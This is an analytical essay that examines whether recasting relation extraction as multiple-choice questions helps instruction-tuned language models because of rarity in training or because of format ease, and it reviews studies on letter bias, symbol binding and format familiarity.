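Zhang and colleagues call the FLAN-T5 models ideal for checking their hypothesis, because relation extraction is known to be so rare among their training tasks. The models also come in five sizes. These are the F1 scores on the full test sets:

| Model | Parameters | Average, plain | Average, multiple choice | SemEval, plain | SemEval, multiple choice |
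|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 million | 18.1 | 23.7 | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Base | 250 million | 19.8 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Large | 780 million | 33.5 | 40.5 | 21.5 | 19.3 |
| XL | 3 billion | 45.3 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 42.1 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 45.2 | 53.9 | 28.6 | 43.5 |

A summary table in the paper gives somewhat higher averages for the three smallest models, but it also shows that recasting helps at every size. The gain grows with model size, from about six points to nearly nine. The two smallest models still do poorly at the task, with averages below 26.

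On SemEval, however, multiple choice lowered the scores of the three smallest models and more than halved that of the Base model. Zhang and colleagues think these models may struggle with the long prompt, since each question has 19 options. All five sizes were trained on the same multiple-choice examples, but only the two largest benefited from the format on this dataset. Familiarity with a format is therefore not enough when the question is too demanding for the model.

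The trend did not hold for the larger OpenAI models, which, apart from text-davinci-003, gained less than FLAN-T5 XL and XXL. OpenAI had trained them in several ways besides ordinary instruction tuning, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these other methods may have been less useful for rare tasks.

### The share of relation extraction never varied

Zhang and colleagues write that their results strongly support the hypothesis. A later survey, *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (2023), goes further and attributes the models' poor performance to the scarcity of relation extraction in instruction tuning, though Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not establish that cause.

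The researchers used only ready-made models. They varied the prompt, templates, dataset and model, but not how much relation extraction a model had trained on. Relation extraction made up the same tiny share of the training data for every size of FLAN-T5. The results show that models with little training on relation extraction do better when the task is recast as a multiple-choice question, but they don't show how a model with plenty of such training would respond.

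Rewording can also help with common tasks. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from eight benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming, subjects that are common in current training data, and tested eight models on them. Each rewrite had to preserve the problem's meaning and correct answer. Choosing the best of three kinds of rewriting for each problem raised accuracy by 27.6 per cent on average.

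That figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the best version after seeing the results. A badly matched rewriting could lower the score. The figure still means a gain from rephrasing is weak evidence that the original task was rare in training, since a model may simply perform better on one phrasing of a problem than another.

A direct test of the rarity claim would train copies of one base model on mixtures that differ only in their share of relation extraction, say none, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Each copy would then be tested with both the plain prompt and the multiple-choice version. If rarity is the cause, recasting should help less as the share rises. If multiple choice keeps most of its advantage even at 10 per cent, the cause must be the format itself.

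## The view that multiple choice is simply an easier way to answer

A gain from recasting may be unrelated to the training mixture. QA4RE also turns the labels into plain sentences, writes the two names into every option and has the model answer with a letter instead of a label. Any of these changes might help a model regardless of its training data.

The prompts Zhang and colleagues print also differ in smaller ways. The plain prompt lists the labels, then gives the sentence and the two names, and asks the model to classify the relationship. The multiple-choice prompt puts the sentence before the options and asks twice which option can be inferred from the sentence.

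Both prompts list the permitted answers. Much of the research on multiple choice compares prompts that list the options with prompts that omit them, so the plain prompt should already provide some of the benefits this research reports.

### Probability split among wordings

A language model gives some probability to every possible string of text, so strings that mean the same thing compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model would more readily write "bathtub", which is not on the list. The probability given to "bathtub" doesn't count toward "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score higher even though the model favors a bath.

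Their remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:":

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | lead-in)

With made-up probabilities, "puddle" might have 0.003 after the question and 0.001 after the lead-in, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.0001. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question makes it only three times as likely and makes "whirlpool bath" twenty times as likely, so this scoring picks "whirlpool bath". On CommonsenseQA, where the example comes from, the scoring raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent.

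Relation labels seem vulnerable to the same problem. A model that has identified where Amanda Knox lives might put most of its probability on "resident of" and very little on "per:cities_of_residence". Restricting the output to the listed labels doesn't fully solve this, because a wrong label may still be the most probable one on the list. In multiple choice, the model answers with a letter, which has no synonyms to compete with it for probability.

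Wei and colleagues added the list of options to FLAN's classification prompts for this reason. They point out that a model with many ways of saying "yes" may give the word itself too little probability, and that a list shows the model which wording to use. The plain relation prompt also has a list and asks for the text of an entry, as FLAN's printed examples do. In that respect it is closer to FLAN's format than the lettered version.

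In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured how much probability other wordings of the answers could still take once a model sees the options. Their six models included FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003. They added up the probability of all the listed answers, because other wordings can have at most the remainder. If the top answer has 0.55 and the runner-up 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to the runner-up, it would reach only 0.45, so the model's choice would stay the same.

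When the prompt included the options and two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5 per cent of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Competition is therefore unlikely to explain much of QA4RE's gain. However, the options in these tests were ordinary words and phrases, and competition may affect database codes more.

### Matching an answer to its letter

Answering with a letter also adds a step, because the model has to predict the right phrase and then map it to its symbol (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024). In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call the ability to do this mapping symbol binding. They found that some large models barely have it. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 chose A, and it still chose A when the researchers reversed the order.

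The table compares the accuracy of lettered answers with that of the older method, which scores the text of each option separately. Both methods had five solved examples in the prompt, and the text method's results use the best of three scoring formulas.

| Model | OpenBookQA, text to letter | StoryCloze, text to letter | RACE-m, text to letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 to 41.4 | 76.4 to 70.8 | 57.2 to 50.2 |
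| InstructGPT | 58.4 to 77.4 | 82.4 to 97.6 | 66.8 to 89.6 |
| Codex | 65.6 to 83.0 | 84.0 to 97.4 | 67.0 to 89.2 |

Multiple choice is not easier for every model, since GPT-3, a base model, lost 6 to 16 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly found that showing the options was crucial for FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003 but lowered the accuracy of two base models, OPT 30B and the smaller GPT-3 model curie. They think instruction tuning is the likely reason, but they had no matched pair of models to check this.

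Codex's results are harder to reconcile with the alignment hypothesis. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on Python code, not on questions and answers, yet it gained 13 to 22 points from answering with letters. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly refer to items by a key or a position in a list. Training on code was not enough for CodeParrot, a much smaller model, which scored close to chance on their test of whether a model keeps its answer when the options are reordered.

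The five solved examples may have taught Codex the format, but it also gained 8.3 points on average without any examples. It did worse with letters on ANLI, a set of entailment tests that is probably the closest of the datasets to relation extraction. On the first part of ANLI, accuracy fell from 45.3 to 33.2 per cent, no better than guessing. A single solved example raised the lettered score to 61.7. Codex could use letters in general, but that evidently did not guarantee that it could use them on a new kind of question.

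Answering with a letter does make a model less sensitive to oddly written options. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalization of the options, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points when scored on the option text but only 1.3 when it answered with letters. A string such as "per:city_of_birth" may likewise be easier for a model to read than to write.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the two steps inside Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Just after the last option, the probes could predict which option the model would pick. But when the researchers shuffled the letters, the probes could not predict which letter the model would give until just before the answer. These models therefore still had to choose among the options before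 they could choose a letter. If multiple choice makes relation extraction easier, the benefit probably comes mainly from reading and comparing the options.

### Bias towards certain letters

Some models also favour particular letters regardless of what the options contain. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this bias in 20 models. In one test, reported for six of the models, they moved every right answer to the same position. The accuracy of llama-30B on MMLU rose from 53.1 to 68.2 per cent when every right answer was A, and fell to 41.2 when every one was D. The accuracy of gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, ranged from 60.9 per cent when every right answer was D to 74.2 when every one was C.

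To separate the effect of an answer's letter from that of its place in the list, they shuffled the letters in one test and removed them in another. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of right answers found. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with none. That model's bias came mostly from the letters, though several other models were also biased towards certain positions.

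When the options had no letters, gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the one it chose. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.2 to 66.7 on MMLU and from 84.3 to 84.9 on ARC, a set of school science questions. For this model, at least, answering with a letter was no easier than writing out the option.

In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the bias persisted in models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. They attribute it mainly to weak symbol binding.

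Letter bias could distort results on relation extraction more than on an ordinary exam. In the QA4RE prompts that Zhang and colleagues print, none-of-the-above is always the last option, and on TACRED it is the right answer about four times in five. A model that avoids the last letter will name too many relations, and one that favours it will miss many. Zhang and colleagues report no test with the options in a different order.

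Newer models are less affected by the position of the right answer, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment of moving the right answer on MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, when models were given no solved examples.

| Model | Answering directly | Told to think step by step |
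|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size when the models answer directly. Qwen3-235B's gap is nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. Reasoning before answering helps more consistently than size does. The bias can still return in other languages. For example, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when told to think step by step.

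### Prompts borrowed from other tasks

If the layout of a prompt matters more than its match with the training data, a good layout should help even on tasks it was not written for. In *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, Orlanski (2022) tested 95 prompts from 20 tasks on eight datasets with T0-3B. He ranked the prompts on each dataset by accuracy, with 1 as the best, and compared the median ranks of different kinds of prompt.

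| Kind of prompt | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Choices left out | 52.25 |
| Choices included | 33.12 |
| Choices included, but not set apart | 36.00 |
| Choices set apart, for instance with letters | 22.25 |
| Wording used in T0's training | 50.25 |
| Wording not used in T0's training | 42.00 |

The third and fourth rows most closely match the comparison between the plain prompt and QA4RE, because the model sees the choices in both cases. Setting the choices apart improved the median rank by almost 14 places. On RTE, an entailment dataset, prompts written for a multiple-choice algebra test gave a median accuracy of 71.1 per cent, compared with 61.4 for RTE's own prompts. The prompts written for SemEval-2010 Task 8, one of the four relation benchmarks, had a poor median rank of 66.5 across the eight datasets. The usual way of asking for a relation may therefore cause a model difficulty beyond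 that of the task itself.

These results fit the view that the format is simply easier, especially since unfamiliar wordings did better than familiar ones. But T0 had trained on a lot of multiple choice, so a lettered layout was hardly new to it. Ranks also don't show how small some differences were. On the three parts of ANLI, most of the median accuracies Orlanski reports are within a few points of guessing.

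Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about familiar wording. They asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for existing tasks and compared these with instructions from the models' training data. The average accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 fell from 61.4 to 59.2 with the new instructions. On seven BIG-bench datasets, even an instruction the model had seen in training for a different task did better on average than a correct but new one, as long as both called for the same kind of answer.

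This comparison deserves more weight than the ranks because Sun and colleagues mainly varied the instruction and tested several families of models. But the effect on FLAN-T5 was only about two points, and half a point on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. So unfamiliar wording alone is unlikely to explain the 8.6 points that FLAN-T5 XXL gained on average from QA4RE.

### Adding explanations to the plain prompt

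Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection that readable descriptions of the relations, rather than the question format, might explain the results. They tested this with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one ingredient to measure its effect. They kept the plain prompt but added an explanation from the QA4RE templates after each label. For example, "per:cities_of_residence" was followed by "Entity 1 lives in the city Entity 2". The table gives the results on TACRED, with precision and recall, for the plain prompt, the plain prompt with explanations, and multiple choice, in that order.

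| Model | F1 change, explanations | F1 change, multiple choice | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | +0.5 | +8.6 | 27.2, 27.5, 37.7 | 70.1, 71.8, 65.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | −3.9 | +3.1 | 31.2, 26.8, 35.6 | 73.1, 77.8, 68.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | +1.7 | +11.3 | 36.9, 36.9, 47.7 | 68.8, 76.5, 78.6 |

They conclude that the gains come mainly from the question-answering format. The ablation does show that explanations alone are not enough, but F1 obscures their separate effects on recall and precision. The explanations raised recall for all three models, and for text-davinci-003 they account for 7.7 of the 9.8 points that multiple choice added. They did not raise precision, which improved by 4 to 11 points with multiple choice. The explanations seem to have helped the models recognise relations, while the multiple-choice prompt helped them reject false ones.

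The ablation also leaves several changes bundled together. A model using the explanations had to work out that Entity 1 was Amanda Knox and Entity 2 was Seattle, and then write out a label. In QA4RE, the names were already in place and the answer was a letter. Combining this test with the one on template wording shows which combinations the researchers tried with text-davinci-003:

| What the model chooses from | Names filled in | Form of the answer | F1 on TACRED |
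|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | Label | 48.1 |
| Labels with explanations | No | Label | 49.8 |
| Labels | No | Letter | Not tested |
| The label's words in a stock sentence | Yes | Letter | 48.7 |
| The label's words between the two names | Yes | Letter | 50.1 |
| Readable statements | Yes | Letter | 59.4 |
| Readable statements | Yes | The statement itself | Not tested |

The large gain appeared only when readable wording, filled-in names and a letter answer were combined. The last row would show whether the letter is needed. The gpt-3.5-turbo results without letters suggest it might not be.

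This pattern fits both views of the gain. A clear statement about two named things is easy to check against a sentence, and it also looks more like an ordinary reading-comprehension option than a string of label words does. The ablation left out FLAN-T5, the only model family in the study whose training tasks are public.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that presenting the options together is important. They gave text-davinci-003 the same filled-in statements one at a time and asked whether the sentence implied each one. Its average F1 over the four benchmarks was 35.0, compared with 47.6 for the plain prompt. They attribute the low score partly to the fact that the model was never shown the full list of relations, and partly to a none-of-the-above threshold of 0.5 that did not suit it. Readable, filled-in statements were not enough on their own, even though entailment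 was also a common task in the public mixtures.

### How readily the model names a relation

Recasting also changed how often the models chose none-of-the-above. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct answers, so recall divided by precision equals the number of relations the model predicted divided by the number actually present. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the right number of relations, though not necessarily the right ones.

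For FLAN-T5 XXL on TACRED, precision fell from 52.1 to 40.6 and recall rose from 47.9 to 82.9, so the ratio rose from 0.92 to 2.04. For text-davinci-003, precision and recall both rose, and the ratio fell slightly. These are the ratios for all six models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| FLAN-T5 XL | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
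| ChatGPT | 2.33 | 2.07 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| code-davinci-002 | 2.58 | 1.73 |

With the plain prompt, the models ranged from naming slightly too few relations to naming more than 2.5 times the correct number. With multiple choice, they all named between 1.65 and 2.07 times the correct number. This narrower range suggests that the format largely determines how readily a model says that no relation applies, even though the models were trained differently.

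The wording of the last option may be one reason. The prompt asks which option can be inferred from the sentence, and the last option states that the two things have "no known relations". If the sentence describes two rival candidates and rivalry isn't on the list, the last option is correct as a none-of-the-above answer, but its statement is false because rivalry is a relation. A careful reader might well choose one of the listed relations instead.

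With multiple choice, FLAN-T5 XXL gained more correct answers than extra random guesses would have produced. Assuming 200 true relations in the sample of 1,000 sentences, it named about 224 more relations and got about 70 more right, or 31 per cent of the extra answers. If it had scattered the extra answers at random over the sentences it had previously labelled none-of-the-above, at most 13 per cent would have been right.

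A greater tendency to answer could still explain the 4.6-point gain in F1 from multiple choice on TACRED. Sainz and colleagues raised their entailment system's F1 by almost ten points just by changing its threshold for none-of-the-above. A fair comparison for FLAN-T5 would vary such a threshold for both prompts and check whether multiple choice has better precision at the same recall.

A change in caution does not explain the result for text-davinci-003. A model that only becomes more or less cautious usually gains precision and loses recall, or the reverse, but text-davinci-003 gained about ten points in both. With the multiple-choice prompt, it was better at distinguishing true relations from false ones, whether because the format was familiar or because the options were easier to compare.

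## Whether the gain depends on the formats seen in training

Multiple choice was probably both familiar and easy for most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a gain from recasting fits the alignment hypothesis and the easier-format view equally well. The two explanations predict different results for models with other training and for other formats.

| Case | If the format has to be familiar | If multiple choice is easier in itself |
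|---|---|---|
| A base model | Little gain, unless pretraining taught it the format | A gain, as long as the model can answer with letters |
| A model tuned on little question answering | A smaller gain than usual | About the usual gain |
| Recasting as entailment, another common format | A gain, if the model was tuned on entailment | No particular gain, because the model never sees the options together |

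Zhang and colleagues' results are relevant to the first and last rows, but they cover only OpenAI models, whose training data is private. Other researchers have since run a better test by varying how much a model is trained on a format.

### The model that recasting made worse

Recasting the task as a question lowered the average F1 of text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned model, from 22.3 to 14.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction tuning. A model that has had little practice with questions should not benefit from the recasting.

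The history of OpenAI's models makes this explanation less convincing. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes that history using the company's documentation. The table lists it beside the relation-extraction scores.

| Model | How OpenAI made it | Plain | Multiple choice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised tuning of davinci, the largest GPT-3 | 22.3 | 14.9 | −7.4 |
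| code-davinci-002 | Training on text and source code | 39.8 | 43.9 | +4.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning of code-davinci-002 | 43.2 | 45.9 | +2.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved text-davinci-002, trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences | 47.6 | 55.8 | +8.2 |

OpenAI used the same supervised method to tune text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, training each on answers that people had written and on model outputs that people had given the top rating. Recasting hurt one and helped the other, so the tuning method alone can't explain the effect. OpenAI started from a different model in each case, and the tuning examples may also have differed.

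Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-001 worse than its successors at most tasks, but about level with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 at reading comprehension, so it was not weak at questions in general. They suspect that its supervised tuning included reading comprehension, though OpenAI's documentation does not list the tasks. Their reading-comprehension tests required an answer from the passage, not an option letter, so the model may still have had little practice with multiple choice.

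It was much further behind at entailment. On MNLI, where guessing gives about 33 per cent, it scored 42 to 44 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for text-davinci-003. The multiple-choice prompt asks which option "can be inferred" from the sentence, which is an entailment question, so the model may have understood the format but lacked the entailment skill needed to answer.

However, FLAN-T5 Small, which has 80 million parameters, scored even lower than text-davinci-001 with the plain prompt, yet recasting raised its average by 5.6 points. Its training had included a lot of multiple choice. Comparing these two weak models gives better evidence for the alignment hypothesis than the text-davinci-001 result alone, although they differ in much besides how much multiple choice they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues report only an average for text-davinci-001, so its loss could come mainly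 from SemEval, where the 19 options also hurt the smaller FLAN-T5 models.

### A base model that gained

Zhang and colleagues count code-davinci-002 among their six instruction-tuned models, but OpenAI described it as "a base model" suited to completing code, according to a copy of its model list on the bookmarking site scuttle.klotz.me. Ye and colleagues, who cite the same list, also call it the base of the GPT-3.5 series.

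If that is right, no instruction mixture can account for its gain of 4.1 points. This is the most direct evidence in the 2023 results against the hypothesis as Zhang and colleagues state it. The gain was uneven, at 8.6 points on TACRED and only 0.6 on SemEval, but on TACRED it does not look like the result of chance or of the model simply naming fewer relations. If the sample contained 200 true relations, the model named about 515 relations with the plain prompt and 347 with multiple choice. Only about nine of the 168 answers it dropped would have been right, compared with about 46 if it had dropped answers at random.

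A base model could take this test because it only had to continue the text, not follow instructions. Ye and colleagues found that davinci often gave no usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as "Answer". Zhang and colleagues ended both of their prompts with a cue ("Relationship:" or "Option:") and restricted the base model's output to the listed labels or letters.

The next model in the series, text-davinci-002, added supervised tuning to code-davinci-002. The average rose by 3.4 points with the plain prompt and 2.0 with multiple choice. If tuning had mainly made questions familiar, the multiple-choice gain should have been larger. The 1.4-point difference is too small to rely on, but there is no sign of the predicted effect. The effect does appear between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, where the average rose by 4.4 points with the plain prompt and 9.9 with multiple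 choice. It is impossible to say whether question answering was responsible without knowing what OpenAI trained the model on.

Familiarity with the multiple-choice format could still explain code-davinci-002's gain if the model learned the format in pretraining. That is plausible, since the Codex model that Robinson and colleagues tested was good at answering with letters. But if pretraining alone can make the format familiar enough, the shares of question answering and relation extraction in the instruction mixture do not explain this model's gain, and that part of the original claim does not hold for it.

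### Why entailment did worse than the plain prompt

For the entailment version, in which text-davinci-003 judged each statement separately, Zhang and colleagues took the layout from Super-NaturalInstructions, one of the public mixtures.

| Model and prompt | TACRED | TACREV | Re-TACRED | SemEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, entailment | 41.7 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 22.4 | 35.0 |
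| text-davinci-003, plain | 48.1 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| text-davinci-003, multiple choice | 59.4 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 43.3 | 55.8 |
| DeBERTa-XLarge, entailment | 55.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 | 23.7 | 50.1 |

The entailment format scored lowest for text-davinci-003 on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the none-of-the-above threshold of 0.5, which rejected many true relations, and to judging each relation separately, which left the model exposed to its bias towards some relations.

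A model can rank the relations correctly but miss the threshold, or it can rank them wrongly. Suppose it gives "Knox lives in Seattle" a probability of 0.48 and "Knox was born in Seattle" 0.30. The ranking is correct, but 0.48 is below the threshold, so the answer becomes none-of-the-above. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would fix this. If the model instead gives 0.70 to living there and 0.75 to being born there, the ranking is wrong and no threshold can correct it. In a multiple-choice question, the model could compare the two statements and pick the one that fits the sentence better.

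The threshold probably explains part of the shortfall. Sainz and colleagues gained almost ten points on TACRED by tuning their threshold. The same gain here would raise the average to about 45, still below the plain prompt and far below multiple choice.

The second explanation can't be sufficient, because DeBERTa also judges each statement alone. On Re-TACRED, where both models had the same templates and threshold, DeBERTa scored 64.3 and text-davinci-003 scored 36.8. A simpler possibility is that text-davinci-003 was not very good at entailment. It got about a third of MNLI's examples wrong in Ye and colleagues' tests, whereas DeBERTa had trained specifically on that dataset.

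The result is suggestive but flawed as a test of the alignment hypothesis. It shows that a format can be common in public mixtures and still do worse than the plain prompt, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much entailment data text-davinci-003 was trained on. FLAN-T5 would have been a better subject, since entailment makes up about a ninth of the original FLAN datasets, but Zhang and colleagues report the entailment version only for text-davinci-003. They also give only F1 for that version. If they had reported how often its top-ranked relation was correct on sentences that do state a relation, readers could tell how much of the loss came from the threshold.

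### Giving every model the same practice

Ready-made models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of practice. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) changed the amount of practice directly. They had found that, among 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, those trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with as much computing power. They suspected that the newer models had simply practised the kinds of task in the tests.

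To measure the newer models' lead, they fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. c is the value of log C at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is the improvement per unit of log C after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. ε is random error.

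They then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and measured the lead again. They also tested MMLU in a "cloze" format, in which the model sees the question without a list of options and is scored on which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation. They recast ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), which normally use cloze, as multiple choice.

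| Test and format | Newer models' lead | Lead after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | More than 7 points | No significant lead |
| MMLU, cloze | No significant lead | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, cloze | No significant lead | – |
| ARC and HellaSwag, multiple choice | Roughly as large as on MMLU | No significant lead |

The multiple-choice results are much stronger evidence that familiarity with a format matters than anything in the 2023 relation-extraction results. Recasting the same questions as multiple choice helped newer models relative to older ones, and practice with the format removed the difference. Copies of the older models trained on the practice questions outperformed the originals by slightly more than newer models had outperformed older ones. This lead also disappeared after further training for both groups.

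The training questions did not need to cover the same subjects as the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the training set consists largely of reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. The skill that carried over must have been mostly the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

Familiarity is a matter of degree, however, and can come from pretraining. Without the extra training, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B (an open model with 6.9 billion parameters). After 64,000 practice questions, that threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M. A large enough model thus learns the format from ordinary text, while a small one needs practice. This would make code-davinci-002's gain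 consistent with a real effect of familiarity.

The cloze format doesn't show the model the options, whereas the plain relation-extraction prompt lists the labels. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore show that practice helps a model use a multiple-choice question, but they don't show that it widens the gap between such a question and a list of labels.

### Follow-ups with less training data

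Wang and Heckel wanted to give models the same preparation without a large training set. Their method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the model trains on a single labelled example to learn the form of the task. In the second, it answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times without seeing the right answers, and the method rewards answers that match the majority.

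In published results on mathematical reasoning, specialised versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B score an average of 27 points higher than their base model. This lead almost vanished after the researchers applied their method to all the models. Versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage, so some training does add skill. On a test of clinical diagnosis, base models that started with low scores reached an accuracy comparable to doctors'.

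These findings support one part of the alignment hypothesis, that a poor score can hide a skill the model already has. The role of format is less clear, because the second stage may improve the model's reasoning as well as its grasp of what the task requires. Memorising the test questions doesn't explain the gain, since models that Wang and Heckel trained on half of one benchmark did almost equally well on the other half.

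*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) compares several training mixtures on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The models improved on tasks structured like those in their mixture, but improved little on other kinds of task. Transfer required a match in both format and input length. The length condition may be relevant to SemEval, where the smaller FLAN-T5 models had been trained on the multiple-choice format but did worse with 19 options.

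Model size also mattered here. Training raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Banking77, which has many possible answers, from 22.2 to 60.5 per cent, partly by teaching it to give answers in the required form. The larger model was already good at choosing among many answers. MMLU scores barely changed at either size, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw large gains in older models. Newer models have probably already had most of the multiple-choice training that would help them.

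### Making the training instructions consistent

*Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning* (2023) keeps the tasks the same but changes how they are presented, using a model such as GPT-3.5 to rewrite the instructions of different collections in one format. A T5 model tuned on the rewritten instructions scored 9.3 per cent higher on new tasks in exact match and 7.6 per cent higher in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

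The improvement came from consistency, since the rewriting added no new kinds of task. Recasting, as in QA4RE, changes the test prompt to suit the training data. This method instead rewrites the training data to suit the test prompt, so it works only if the developer knows in advance which format users will choose. "Format" here means the way a collection writes its instructions, so the result provides little evidence on whether a task should be written as a question or a list of labels.

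How much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar instruction also depends on its training and the type of task. Sun and colleagues found only a small loss for FLAN-T5, but other models lost far more on particular tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy when new instructions replaced ones from training.

| Model | Question answering | Yes/no tasks | Choosing a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 |
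| Alpaca 13B | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 |

Unfamiliar wording reduced the performance of the two Alpaca models (Llama models tuned on instructions that another model generated) more when they had to choose a category, as they do with the plain relation prompt, than when they answered questions. A similar weakness could make recasting helpful to Alpaca. It can't explain the gain for FLAN-T5, which lost about as much on questions as on categories.

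### What pretraining already teaches

Pretraining confounds any claim about instruction mixtures, because a gain from recasting could reflect how common each kind of wording was in the pretraining text. The string "per:cities_of_residence" must be very rare in ordinary text, while sentences like "she lives in Seattle" are common. Recasting replaces the rare wording with the common one, so it could help even if the instruction mixture had contained plenty of relation extraction. The template experiment fits this explanation, because text-davinci-003 gained little from multiple choice when the options kept the label's own words.

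Models also learn some formats much earlier in pretraining than others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when a model can first answer correctly about a fact in different task formats.

| Task | Training step at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negated question | 868,000 |
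| Judging whether a single statement is true | Only in a later stage of pretraining |

The ability to answer multiple-choice questions appeared fairly early in pretraining, before any instruction tuning, and the ability to verify a single statement came much later. This order fits the relation-extraction results, in which a base model gained from multiple choice and text-davinci-003 did badly at judging statements one by one. The parallel is only suggestive, because checking a fact from memory is a different skill from checking a statement against a sentence.

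The same study partly supports the easier-format view. When a fact had appeared on one task, the researchers checked whether it also appeared on the others by the expected step. It did in 72.3 per cent of cases for multiple choice, 49.7 per cent for open questions and 31.9 per cent for sentence completion. Multiple choice seems to be a relatively reliable way to elicit facts a model has learned, once the model can handle the format.

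Newer base models are harder to use as a comparison because they may have practiced common task formats during pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and that the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. A gain from recasting in one of these models would not show that recasting works without familiarity with the format.

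### An experiment that would separate the two views

Varying only the share of relation extraction would test whether rarity is the cause. To separate the two views as well, researchers would tune one base model on mixtures that also differ in their share of multiple-choice question answering. Pythia would be a reasonable base, since its pretraining data probably contains few such tasks. Question answering could make up 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the examples and relation extraction 0, 1 or 10 per cent, giving nine mixtures. Translation and summarisation could fill the rest to keep every mixture the same size. Researchers would then test each tuned model with both the plain and the multiple-choice prompt.

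If the effects are roughly linear, the gain from recasting is:

gain = b + e × q + f × r

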